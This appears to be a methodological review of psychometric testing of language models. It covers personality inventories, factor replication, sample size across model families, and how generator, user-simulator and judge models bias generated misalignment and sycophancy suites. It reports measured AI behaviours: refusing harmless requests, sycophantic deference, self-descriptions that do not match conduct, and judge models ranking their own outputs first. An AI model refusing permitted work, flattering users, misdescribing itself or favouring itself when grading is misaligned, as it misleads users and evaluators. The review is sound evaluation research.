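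Beyond a habit of saying yes, the bias includes a lean toward one end of the scale, high for some models and low for others. This lean is fairly stable within one inventory, so a recognizable profile is weak evidence of a trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models' profiles drift between English and Chinese but remain identifiable, a result that a steady response bias could also produce.

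#### How far the result extends

The separation of trait from bias is convincing, but the remaining 10–19% is not necessarily personality. A model that gives socially desirable answers will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", so the formula counts this habit as part of the trait. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) reports shifts toward desirable answers of about one human standard deviation in GPT-4 and Llama 3. Reversing the items reduced this bias but did not remove it.

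The 81–90% also comes from a pool of mostly open-weight models, many of them small. Five models gave the same number for every item, and without them the shares fall to roughly 78–87%. The ten proprietary models showed about half as much bias as the open-weight ones, averaged over the inventories with reversed items (0.23 against 0.48), but ten models are too few to estimate the shares reliably. Meyer and colleagues found no significant decline in bias with size among the open-weight models. But the strongest correlation between size and bias was -0.25, and with 46 models its 95% confidence interval extends to about -0.5, so a substantial decline is possible.

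The researchers' conclusion that even the most capable models remain outside the human range is less well supported. Compared with the median person, the proprietary models had no more bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. The case for a consistent gap depends on comparing the models with the average human, which the researchers do to remove noise from individual answers. But averaging over thousands of people also lets opposite biases cancel, so people look less biased than they individually are.

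### An inventory written for language models

Poor results on a human inventory may mean that the questions are wrong for language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about behaviors on which these models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were direct statements that the model rated from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios in which it chose among four replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

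The factor analysis used only the direct statements and kept 100 of them. They formed five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

The models did differ on these items, with average responsiveness ranging from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Contreras reports that the same models also spread widely on a standard Big Five inventory, but those profiles are in z-scores, which always have a standard deviation of one, however similar the models are. That spread therefore does not contradict the finding of only 3%.

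#### Replication on the same models

Contreras checked the factors by estimating them separately from runs 1–15 and runs 16–30. Tucker's φ between the two halves was at least 0.957 for every factor, and alpha was at least 0.930. This is good evidence that random variation between runs did not create the factors. It is much weaker evidence that they would appear in other models, because both halves contain the same 25 models, whose factor scores hardly changed (all correlations were at least 0.965).

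The small pool matters because 25 models can differ from their average in only 24 independent ways. Even if the 240 items had nothing in common, the five largest components would explain roughly 31% of the variance between models by chance, and the five factors explain 31.2% of the total variance. The comparison is approximate because the total includes variation between runs, but the amount explained gives little support to the factors. Shuffling each item's scores among the models and repeating the analysis would give a proper baseline. The content of the items is better evidence, because a chance grouping would be unlikely to put disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers in one factor. Responsiveness is harder to defend this way, because its items come from 11 of the 12 topics that Contreras wrote about.

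Response bias may also have inflated some of these alphas. When the Big Five extraversion scale gave an alpha of only 0.167, Contreras dropped its reversed items, and alpha rose to 0.932. A response bias would produce this rise, according to Meyer and colleagues' formula. The boldness and verbosity scales have few items that load in the opposite direction, so their high alphas could be due to response bias too.

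#### Leaving out each developer

When Contreras removed one developer at a time and refitted the factors, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed on their original factor in every refit. In 13 of the 17 refits, φ with the original solution was at least 0.90 for all five factors.

But 13 of the developers contributed only one model, and dropping one of 25 models should change little, so the informative refits are those that removed more than one.

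| Developer left out | Models removed | Lowest φ of any factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.806 |
| Google | 3 | 0.839 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 0.611 |

In all three, at least one factor fell below the 0.85 usually required for fair similarity. Similarity was lowest for the verbosity factor when OpenAI's models were left out. This factor may partly reflect a contrast between OpenAI's models and the rest, or any pool of 21 models may give unstable factors. Repeating the analysis many times, leaving out four randomly chosen models each time, would help distinguish these explanations.

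The φ values may also be too high, because Contreras rotated each refit to resemble the original solution before comparing them, and because the two pools share at least 21 models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that φ is biased when the researcher searches for the best alignment between factors.

A CFA of the 100 items on the second half of the runs fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.528 and an RMSEA of 0.079. Letting every item load on every factor raised the CFI to 0.646, and a CFA with only the six strongest items per factor reached 0.813. CFI tends to fall as tests get longer, which is one reason Contreras relies on congruence instead. The paper describes the CFA as a test of "strict factorial invariance", but the CFA pools all the models and compares no groups. A multi-group test would have been difficult anyway, because it needs a factor model that fits and no developer contributed more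 than four models.

### Self-reports and behavior

Contreras then checked whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior. The test used 20 ordinary user prompts, four for each factor, which invited the relevant behavior without requiring it. For example, one asked for restaurant recommendations and left room for strong opinions. Each model answered each prompt five times, which gave 2,500 responses. Three judge models rated the responses, though none rated those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

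The table shows how well the factors replicated and how the different measures correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | φ between halves | Self-report and human ratings | Judge and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.976 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.973 | -0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.968 | -0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.957 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.961 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

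Self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.18. Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51, so the models did behave in detectably different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

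Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, which would limit the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78 even if self-reports captured the behavior perfectly. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71, but those for the other four factors stay between -0.18 and 0.26. Even the verbosity result is limited, because models' self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote.

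The result is more certain for the average than for any single factor. With 25 models, the confidence interval for responsiveness runs from -0.21 to 0.46, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The twenty prompts also cover only a narrow range of behavior.

Still, the study shows that a stable structure is not evidence that a test predicts behavior. The φ values compare one set of self-descriptions with another, so even high values don't measure what the models do when a user asks for help. Likewise, if an invariance test found the same loadings and intercepts in every family, researchers could compare the families' self-descriptions, but they would still need separate evidence about behavior.

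Studies that used tests written for people found a similar gap. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) covers 11 models that answered a Big Five inventory while playing personas. Alpha averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 across the traits, about as high as in human data, but the traits predicted behavior only weakly, at about 0.06 to 0.07. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The tests correlated with one another as theory predicts, but none of them matched the models' behavior on related tasks.

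Answering a questionnaire can also affect the behavior it is supposed to predict. In the study of 11 models, several models often deferred to users when the sycophancy test and the questionnaire were in separate conversations, but deferred less when both were in the same conversation. Testing only in a shared conversation would therefore have overstated how well self-reports match behavior in ordinary use.

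Contreras's scenario items ask about the same topics as the direct statements, but the models' scores on the two formats had an average correlation of -0.067. A model that rated itself as highly sycophantic was, on average, no more likely than the others to choose the sycophantic reply in a scenario. Noise probably lowered the correlation, since there were only five scenarios per topic, and the 12 topics were not supported as separate factors. Still, with an average this close to zero, there is little reason to treat the two formats as interchangeable. A developer who wants to know whether a scenario suite is invariant would have to test the scenarios, even if a questionnaire about the same behavior had already been found invariant.

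## AI models as a sample of test-takers

The p-value of a DIF test depends on how many respondents each group has, which is harder to count for language models than for students. A researcher can quickly produce thousands of extra answer sheets by rerunning the same models, giving them new personas or downloading more fine-tuned copies, but most of these sheets add far less information than another student's would.

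### What counts as a respondent

The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

| Respondent | What varies between respondents | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated run | Random word choice | How consistently does this model respond? |
| A model under a persona prompt | The character it plays | Does this model reproduce differences between people? |
| A checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights) | Amount or kind of training | How did training change the responses? |
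| A released model | Developer, data, size and training | Do the items work the same way across these models? |
| A lineage (a base model and everything trained from it) | The original training run | Would the result hold for new base models? |

A company choosing between two particular models does not need to generalize to other models, so repeated runs are the right sample. A few hundred runs of a scenario will show quite precisely how often each model gives in. But a claim that the scenario works differently for Claude models in general also covers untested models, so supporting it requires testing several models per family, preferably from different lineages.

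A model's settings are also part of the respondent. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 frontier models 84 programming tasks in the Roblox game engine, with 16 attempts per task. They describe every result as a property of the model together with its scaffold, meaning the system prompt, tools and limits around it. They used one scaffold throughout and set reasoning effort to high for every model family. If they had run the GPT models at low effort and the Claude models at high effort, the effect of effort would have looked like a difference between families.

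### Why 750 runs are not 750 respondents

Contreras gave the same inventory to 25 models 30 times each, which produced 750 answer sheets. How much these are worth depends on ρ, the share of the variance in scores that lies between models. With M models and R runs of each, the effective number of respondents is

n = MR / (1 + (R-1)ρ)

The effective number n would be 750 if ρ were 0, meaning that runs of one model differed as much as runs of different models, and 25 if ρ were 1, meaning that every run of a model was identical. Contreras's factor scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with those from the last 15, which implies a ρ of about 0.65 or more. n is then at most 38, so the 750 sheets estimate the average score of such models about as precisely as one run each from 38 different models would. More runs of the same models could not raise n above 39.

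Repeated runs are more useful for studying how one model responds to one item. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built banks of generated items for four behaviors, including resistance to sycophancy over several turns, and ran each item 40 times on each of nine models. This gives 40 times as much statistical information about a model's chance of passing an item as a single run. It also helps distinguish bad luck from misfit. A strong model may fail an easy item once by chance, but if it fails 38 times out of 40, the item probably works differently for that model.

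Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate each item's difficulty from only nine models, then hold the difficulties fixed to place new models on the scale. The one assumption they state about coverage is that the nine models span the ability range of the models to be tested. A new model could fall well inside that range and still belong to a family for which some items have DIF, in which case the fixed difficulties would misplace it.

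Extra runs often add little information even about a single model. In the Roblox study, the model passed all 16 runs or failed all 16 in 55% of model-task pairs.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of models from the number of repeats per model. Its simulations use 25 to 1,000 models, with five repeats per response type for each model. The simulated responses are independent once the parameters are set, so no two models share idiosyncrasies.

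### Models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuned copies of a base model start from the same weights. Models by different developers can also be related, because many are trained on the same web pages and sometimes one model is trained on the outputs of another (distillation).

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed how 1,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard answered MMLU's 14,042 questions. The 1,000 entries represented 869 distinct checkpoints but only 50 combinations of base family and size, or about 17 checkpoints per combination.

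Paquin and Jain consider shared base models harmless for estimating item difficulty. When they split the models at random into two halves of 500, the difficulties from the two halves had a correlation of 0.992. But a random split puts models built from the same base model in both halves, so the high correlation shows that the difficulties are precise for this mix of models and is much weaker evidence of how they would change with new base models. A better test would keep all the descendants of a base model in the same half.

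They also repeated one of their model-level analyses on the 869 checkpoints, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.002. They conclude that redundancy inflates significance but not effect size. But this check removes only 13% of the pool and leaves the fine-tuned relatives in place. Repeating it with one model from each of the 50 combinations would be more convincing.

The Roblox study shows that related models can cluster strongly in ability. Turkel and colleagues fitted an item response model that treated the 13 models as unrelated, and 76% of the variance in ability still lay between the four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM). Adding family to the statistical model raised this share only to 79%, so treating the models as unrelated did not create the clustering. When they shuffled the family labels, the share fell to 25%, as expected by chance with 13 models in four groups.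 With this much clustering, the 13 models give roughly as much information about average ability as four or five independent models would.

This clustering in the trait is impact, and a DIF test can in principle allow for it by matching models on trait level. A more serious problem is that related models may respond alike to an item for reasons unrelated to their trait level. If a base model has learned an odd association with some phrase in a scenario, all 17 of its fine-tuned copies may inherit it, and the usual tests will treat their responses as 17 independent pieces of evidence.

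Suppose an item's location varies between lineages with a standard deviation of 0.5, for reasons unrelated to the developer, and each of two families has four lineages. The difference between the families' average locations then has a standard error of at least

√(0.5²/4 + 0.5²/4) = 0.35

no matter how many fine-tuned copies the researcher adds. About one item in 20 would show a gap of 0.7 or more by chance. With a=1, that is a delta of about 1.6, which is large DIF on the ETS scale, and a test that treats every checkpoint as independent could give it a tiny p-value.

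Paquin and Jain's own comparison of families has this problem. They sorted models into ten bands by ability and used the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to compare 319 Llama models with three other families. They found moderate or large DIF on 43% of the questions for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. These figures describe the models on the leaderboard, but they are weaker evidence of how the next Solar or Yi model would respond, because each family's entries may derive from only a few base models.

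One solution is to keep a single model from each lineage. Another is to keep every model and use a permutation test that shuffles family labels among whole lineages. With four lineages per family, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight lineages into two equal groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. For a suite of 300 scenarios, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00017. Reaching that threshold takes at least eight lineages per family, even if the two families respond in completely opposite ways.

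### Estimating items from a small pool

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive of responses from 444 models, but its individual datasets cover only 11 to 252 models each. Studies of human exams assume much larger samples. In one simulated condition in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), a test for one form of DIF detected it 47% of the time with 1,000 test-takers and 97% of the time with 4,000.

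A small pool of models limits what anyone can learn about an item. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 29 models, so the observed pass rate of an item can take only 30 values. Sometimes an item's discrimination has no finite estimate, because if every model above some trait level passes the item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that small samples make such problems more likely.

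Researchers can prevent this with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. With 13 models, however, the prior largely sets the scale of the results. When Turkel and colleagues loosened their prior, the median discrimination fell from 1.96 to 0.42, and the range of difficulty widened from about 5 units to 27. The order of the tasks hardly changed. But six tasks that no model solved were among the 12 with the highest discrimination under both priors, although they provide no information about which models are better. Turkel and colleagues therefore call the fit a diagnostic rather than a precise measurement, and rely on the order of the tasks instead of the values.

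Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied these problems by simulation. They took item parameters and distributions of capability from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial responses under three common item response models. Since they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them:

- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the trait and finds the item parameters that make the responses most probable on average over it.
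- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of plausible parameter values.
- Variational inference replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that is quicker to fit.
- A neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator uses one network for the AI models and another for the items.

One study compared estimation methods across 18,000 conditions, testing whether each could run at all and how reliably it inferred the models' rankings, their predicted performance and the characteristics of the items. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when capability was not normally distributed. AI benchmarks often have both problems, because they combine thousands of items with a small, clustered pool of models. A DIF analysis divides that pool into families, leaving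 even fewer models in each group.

The HarmBench and MMLU audits both used variational inference. The results from Jiang and colleagues are another reason for caution about the HarmBench audit's two-parameter fit. They don't show that either audit's estimates are wrong, because Jiang and colleagues did not test either audit.

The shape of the distribution matters because many programs assume that most respondents are near the average. A pool of AI models may instead have a cluster of small, weak models and a cluster of large, strong ones, with few in between. The responses then provide little information about the exact location of items in the gap, so the estimates there depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Human samples can also depart from a normal distribution. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) compares normal and flexible distributions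 in 504 datasets. In more than half of them, the two differed by at least 10 percentage points of cumulative probability somewhere on the scale. The test's estimated reliability usually changed little if the item estimates stayed fixed, but refitting everything changed it more in some datasets. Item estimates and individual scores did not change in parallel, so stable scores don't guarantee stable item estimates.

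Stewart and colleagues kept to pass/fail scoring in their main analysis because a model of the full HarmBench ratings would have to estimate several thresholds per item from the same small pool of AI models. Citing a 2026 article by Botter, one of the audit's authors, they argue that accurate prediction isn't enough to show that such thresholds are right when some ratings are rare and the AI models are related. For example, if only three AI models receive a rating of 2 on an item, and all three are fine-tuned from the same base model, the threshold depends on a single lineage. If one of the three responses were hidden, it could probably still be predicted well from the other two because they come from related models.

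*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports more favorable evidence for small pools. Its difficulty estimates from 12 models stayed stable when each model was left out in turn. But each refit kept 11 of the 12 models, so only a very unusual model could have changed the estimates much. The paper also tested the stability of difficulty but not discrimination, which is harder to estimate.

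### Size is a continuous variable

Researchers could group models by size, as with family, and compare small models with large ones, but the result depends on the cutoff they choose. Suppose an item's location rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and the pool has models of 1, 8, 12 and 100 billion parameters. With a cutoff at 10 billion, the two groups' average locations differ by 0.54. This greatly overstates the difference of 0.09 between the 8-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, and understates the difference of 1.0 between the smallest and largest models.

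A moderated model avoids the cut by letting the parameters change gradually with size. For one item, it can be written as

ln(P/(1-P)) = a(θ - b - dx)

θ = κx + u

where x is the logarithm of the parameter count. The coefficient κ is how much the trait itself changes with size, which is impact, and u is the part of the trait that size does not explain. The coefficient d is how far the item's location moves with size among models with the same trait level, which is DIF. The researcher can let the discrimination a change with x as well. Psychometricians call the general approach moderated nonlinear factor analysis. A simpler version replaces the family variable in the earlier logistic regression with x.

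Moderated models need anchors, as family comparisons do, because when d is the same for every item, the responses depend only on κ - d.

The logarithm of training compute is a reasonable starting point for tests of ability. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that Truong and colleagues found estimated ability rises linearly with it. Sycophancy and refusal may not scale the same way, because they depend heavily on what developers do after the main training run.

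Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that ordinary factor analysis of leaderboard results produces a dominant factor that seems to be little more than a proxy for size. Kearns's alternative, in which size predicts capabilities and capabilities predict scores, removed the dominant factor and fitted better on indices that reward simplicity. But it allows size to affect scores only through capabilities, so it assumes that size causes no DIF. Testing that assumption requires including the direct effect d.

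Guessing can also create false differences between weak and strong models. Paquin and Jain estimated how steeply each model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell as the questions required more steps of reasoning. The slope seemed steeper for stronger models, with a correlation of -0.77 between slope and ability. But a model that guesses gets about 25% of four-option questions right however many steps they require, so its slope is nearly flat. When they simulated data with guessing and no real difference in sensitivity, the correlation was -0.90. After they added guessing to the item response model, a small real effect remained (-0.086 log-odds units per standard deviation of reasoning depth, for each unit of ability). A safety suite could produce the same kind of false difference, because models that hardly ever show the behavior will look insensitive to every feature of the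 scenarios.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Developers often release a base model, which continues text, together with a version tuned to follow instructions. The two have the same size and original training data, so comparing them within pairs keeps differences in either from affecting the result. The Roblox study used a related kind of pairing, by task, because every model attempted the same tasks. The smallest reliably detectable difference between a typical pair of models was 9.2 percentage points with this pairing, compared with 18.3 if the analysis ignored it.

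To test one scenario, the researcher looks at the pairs in which only one version shows the behavior. Under the Rasch model, for a given pair,

P(only the base version shows it) / P(only the tuned version shows it) = exp(θ_base - θ_tuned)

The scenario's location b cancels out, so if tuning shifts the trait by the same amount in every pair, this ratio should be the same for every scenario without DIF.

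Suppose there are 20 pairs of base and tuned versions, and across the suite the base version shows the behavior in 75% of disagreements. This corresponds to tuning lowering the trait by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. On one scenario, 14 pairs disagree, and the base version shows the behavior in 12 of them. McNemar's test, which compares the split with 50/50, gives a p-value of 0.01. This is evidence that tuning reduces the behavior, but not evidence of DIF, because a count of 12 or more out of 14 would occur 28% of the time if the scenario followed the suite-wide rate of 75%.

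On another scenario, the base version shows the behavior in only 4 of 14 disagreements. If the expected share is 75%, the probability of a count that low is about 0.0003. This does suggest DIF, because the scenario brings out the behavior much more often in tuned models than in base models, while most scenarios bring it out less often. This may be because the scenario relies on a chat format, which base models continue as text instead of answering.

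The model pairs may not be independent. If 20 pairs come from three developers, each with its own tuning method, the test has closer to three independent respondents than 20. A change in average scores, such as the one Zierahn and colleagues found between base and tuned models, also doesn't show whether individual items changed meaning.

Different kinds of tuning can also change a model's profile. In the MMLU audit, 83.5% of models had a standing on science and mathematics questions within a quarter of a standard deviation of their standing on the rest. The exceptions were mostly relatively better at science and mathematics, and Paquin and Jain describe them as tuned for reasoning. Matching models on total score would therefore produce DIF in their favor on science questions, as in the earlier example of a refusal suite with two traits.

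### When family, size, date and capability change together

Newer models tend to be more capable, and some developers release mostly small models while others release mostly large ones. A regression can include both family and size, but the correlation between them makes their estimated effects less precise. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance of the estimated family effect is multiplied by 1/(1-0.9²), or about five, which is like losing four-fifths of the models. Many closed models can't be included in such an analysis because their developers don't publish parameter counts.

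Sometimes two model families do not overlap in ability. In the Roblox study, the three Gemini models passed between 50.6% and 51.6% of their attempts, and the five GPT models passed between 40.0% and 47.3%, so no GPT model has a Gemini match of similar ability. An item response model would still estimate DIF between the two families, but the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

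Comparing older and newer models within a family at least holds the developer constant. Claude, GPT and GLM each gained about 6 percentage points from their older to their newer model, but on different kinds of task, while Gemini's overall rate hardly changed. The newer models might also have seen the published tasks during training. To check this, Turkel and colleagues tested whether the gap between 46 tasks released in October 2025 without public solutions and 38 tasks released in April 2026 with public solutions changed from older to newer models. This amounts to a DIF test for a whole group of items. They averaged the nine pairs of older and newer models within families and treated the four families as the independent units. The average change was -1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -6.9 to 5.0. Counting families was the right choice, and the wide interval realistically shows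 how little four families can establish.

Paquin and Jain estimated item difficulties separately from 99 early models, such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, and from 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.832, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.967. After accounting for that error, the two sets share roughly three-quarters of their variation, so many questions became relatively easier or harder between generations.

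The date may not be responsible for the changes. The two groups consist of different families and probably differ in capability, and the item response model did not account for guessing, which distorts difficulty estimates most when the AI models are weak. A cleaner comparison would hold developer and size constant, for example by comparing models built on Llama 2 70B with models built on Llama 3 70B. Each side would still have only one lineage, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with several developers' models before attributing the changes to the generation.

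## How the generating and judging models can change what an item measures

In a generated suite, one language model writes the scenario, another may play the user, and another scores the result. Each of these steps can make an item work differently for different model families. In an exam, by contrast, every student reads the same questions, and a fixed key usually decides the score.

There appears to be no published formal DIF test of a generated misalignment suite. The closest is the HarmBench audit by Stewart and colleagues, but HarmBench is a fixed benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* estimates DIF between model families on capability benchmarks. The evidence about generators and judges comes from studies that each examine a single step, and many of these studies used tests of ability or writing quality. They show how DIF could arise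 in a suite like Bloom's, but not how much there is.

### Writing the scenarios

A model may do better on a test that it wrote than on other tests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this self-bias. They start from a model's relative performance, which is its accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test:

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test - relative performance on a human-written test

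Dividing a model's score by the average score adjusts for differences in test difficulty. If a model scores 60% on a human-written test where the average is also 60%, its relative performance is 1.0. If it then scores 44% on its own, harder test, where the average is 40%, its relative performance is 1.1. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.1.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. Measured against two human-written benchmarks, their self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures probably underestimate the bias of a few models that did relatively worse on all the generated tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute those results to training data that contained the human-written questions and inflated the models' baseline.

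The researchers also measured three causes separately. To isolate wrong labels, they had each model supply the answer key for human-written questions. To isolate question domain, they had the model write the questions, then used o3-mini as a stand-in for people to rephrase and answer them. To isolate style, they had the model only rephrase human-written questions.

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
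|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Full self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |

(The causes overlap, so they add up to more than the full self-bias.)

Most of the advantage comes from wrong labels, because a model that puts a wrong answer in the key tends to give the same answer when it takes the test. Sycophancy scenarios have no answer key, so the smaller effects of domain and style are a better guide to how the writing alone might affect results. On a behavioral test, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Familiar wording helps a model solve a problem, but in a safety scenario it might make the model more cooperative or make the test easier to recognize.

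Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias mainly by pooling questions from several generators. In mathematics, correcting the topics, style and labels lowered it only from 0.12 to 0.10. Pooling then lowered it to 0.022, and giving less weight to the more biased generators lowered it further to 0.014. Dilution explains most of the drop from pooling. If five models each write a fifth of the questions, each has its advantage on only a fifth of the test, which would reduce a self-bias of 0.10 to 0.02. The individual questions may be as biased as before. Pooling would still help a DIF analysis, because methods that don't need anchor items chosen in advance work better when DIF favors different families on different items.

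*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated the texts into English. Self-bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative value means the model ranks better on its own test.

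| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only writes the texts | -0.124 | -0.239 | -0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and scores the translations | -0.261 | -0.294 | -0.550 |

An independent translation metric scored the results when the models only wrote the texts. When the models also did the scoring, each ranked itself first. Claude ranked last on average in the other two models' tests.

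Repetitive writing seems to be part of the cause. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Xu and colleagues compared each model's 50 least varied texts with its 50 most varied. The bias from writing shrank from -0.240 to -0.170 for Gemini and from -0.296 to -0.195 for GPT, and went from -0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. They describe Claude's improvement as more modest, but by these figures it is the largest.

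The problem may be smaller in English, the language of the published Bloom examples. On a chat task with English prompts, the self-bias was -0.018 for Gemini, 0.005 for Claude and -0.205 for GPT. Xu and colleagues call these values near zero, which doesn't fit GPT's. However, GPT's test gave all three models better ranks than the other tests did, presumably because it produced more ties. With each test's general leniency subtracted, each model ranks slightly better on its own test, by about 0.06 for Gemini and GPT and 0.10 for Claude.

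Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 write behavioral scenarios to test for political bias. They compared the content of the scenarios, not how different targets responded. The four models chose similar topics, but Claude and Grok mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok's questions leaned Democratic much more often than the others', Kimi wrote more conservative-leaning ones, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. When Claude could search the web, its questions became mostly neutral and about policy.

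A developer might train its models to discuss policy but decline requests for political opinions. Compared with models without this training, those models would look less biased on Claude's suite than on GPT-5's, even though both suites are meant to measure political bias. Choosing the generator that writes the best scenarios does not solve this problem. In *CuBEs* (2026), a study of culturally specific evaluations, human annotators preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's scenarios in 32 of 40 pairs. That is a good reason to use Sonnet 4.5, but people can prefer a scenario that favors one model family.

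### Delivering the scenarios

In Bloom's default mode, the rollout model (the model that plays the user) adapts to the target's replies. Suppose a scenario opens with a user who claims to receive messages from the dead. One target disagrees at once, so the rollout model has the user start pleading. Another gives a vague reply, so the rollout model has the user make bolder claims. Both targets started with the same scenario, but they answer different messages from the second turn on.

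If an item changes with the respondent, it has no common discrimination (a) or difficulty (b) to compare, and item-level DIF is undefined. Computerized adaptive exams avoid this problem because they choose from a bank of fixed questions with known difficulties, whereas a rollout model writes new questions as it goes.

The simplest solution is to give every target the same prompts, as Bloom's static single-turn mode does. For longer conversations, the researcher can write all the user's turns in advance, although some will then fit the target's replies badly. Alternatively, the researcher can treat the scenario and the rollout model together as the item. A DIF test could then show that the whole procedure works differently in two model families, but not whether the difference comes from the targets or from the pressure the rollout model put on them.

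Conversations can also differ in length, because the rollout model may stop once it judges that the behavior has appeared. In one of Gupta's experiments, with up to 25 turns, it stopped too early in 45% of runs. If a target has an independent 20% chance of showing the behavior on each turn, the behavior will appear in 67% of five-turn conversations but only 36% of two-turn ones. A rollout model that tends to stop earlier with one family would therefore lower that family's measured rate.

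Changing the rollout model can greatly change how well a scenario distinguishes altered from unaltered targets. For three of the artificial quirks, Gupta and colleagues gave the same 50 scenarios to four rollout models, with Opus 4.1 as the judge throughout. One quirk made the target increasingly cheerful as the conversation went on. For that quirk, the altered and unaltered targets differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 was the rollout model, and by about 6 points with the other rollout models. This shows that the rollout model is part of the item along with the written scenario, though it doesn't show DIF between families, because the targets were all Claude models.

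Even a small change in how the simulated user talks can affect an item's difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o played both the user and the agent under test on 18 tasks. When the researchers told the simulated user to say "please" and "thank you" less often, 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, although the overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%. Some tasks would probably have moved in any rerun, so a second run with the original instructions would have been a useful comparison.

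*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares how much the target, the judge and the auditor (the model that questions the target) influence scores. It uses partial eta-squared, the share of variance that a factor explains after setting aside the variance due to the other factors. When the strongest model served as both an auditor and a judge, this was 0.46 for the target, 0.39 for the auditor and 0.18 for the judge, so the choice of auditor mattered almost as much as the choice of target. These are average effects and not DIF, since an auditor could lower every target's score equally. But the strongest auditor pushed even the safe targets to the bottom of the scale, and items on which every model gets the same score can't reveal DIF.

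### Several versions of one scenario

Bloom can also save effort by writing a few scenarios and altering each several times. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 items contains ten scenarios, each in five versions. The earlier formula for repeated runs gives an effective number of items of 50/(1+4ρ), where ρ is the share of the variance in item results that lies between scenarios. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 items provide about as much information about the behavior in general as 17 unrelated ones.

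The same problem affects other automated audits. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an auditor tested each version of a model 1,500 times, using 100 starting instructions for each of 15 kinds of failure. The paper warns that it calculates its simple standard errors as if the 1,500 audits were independent, although scores cluster by kind of failure.

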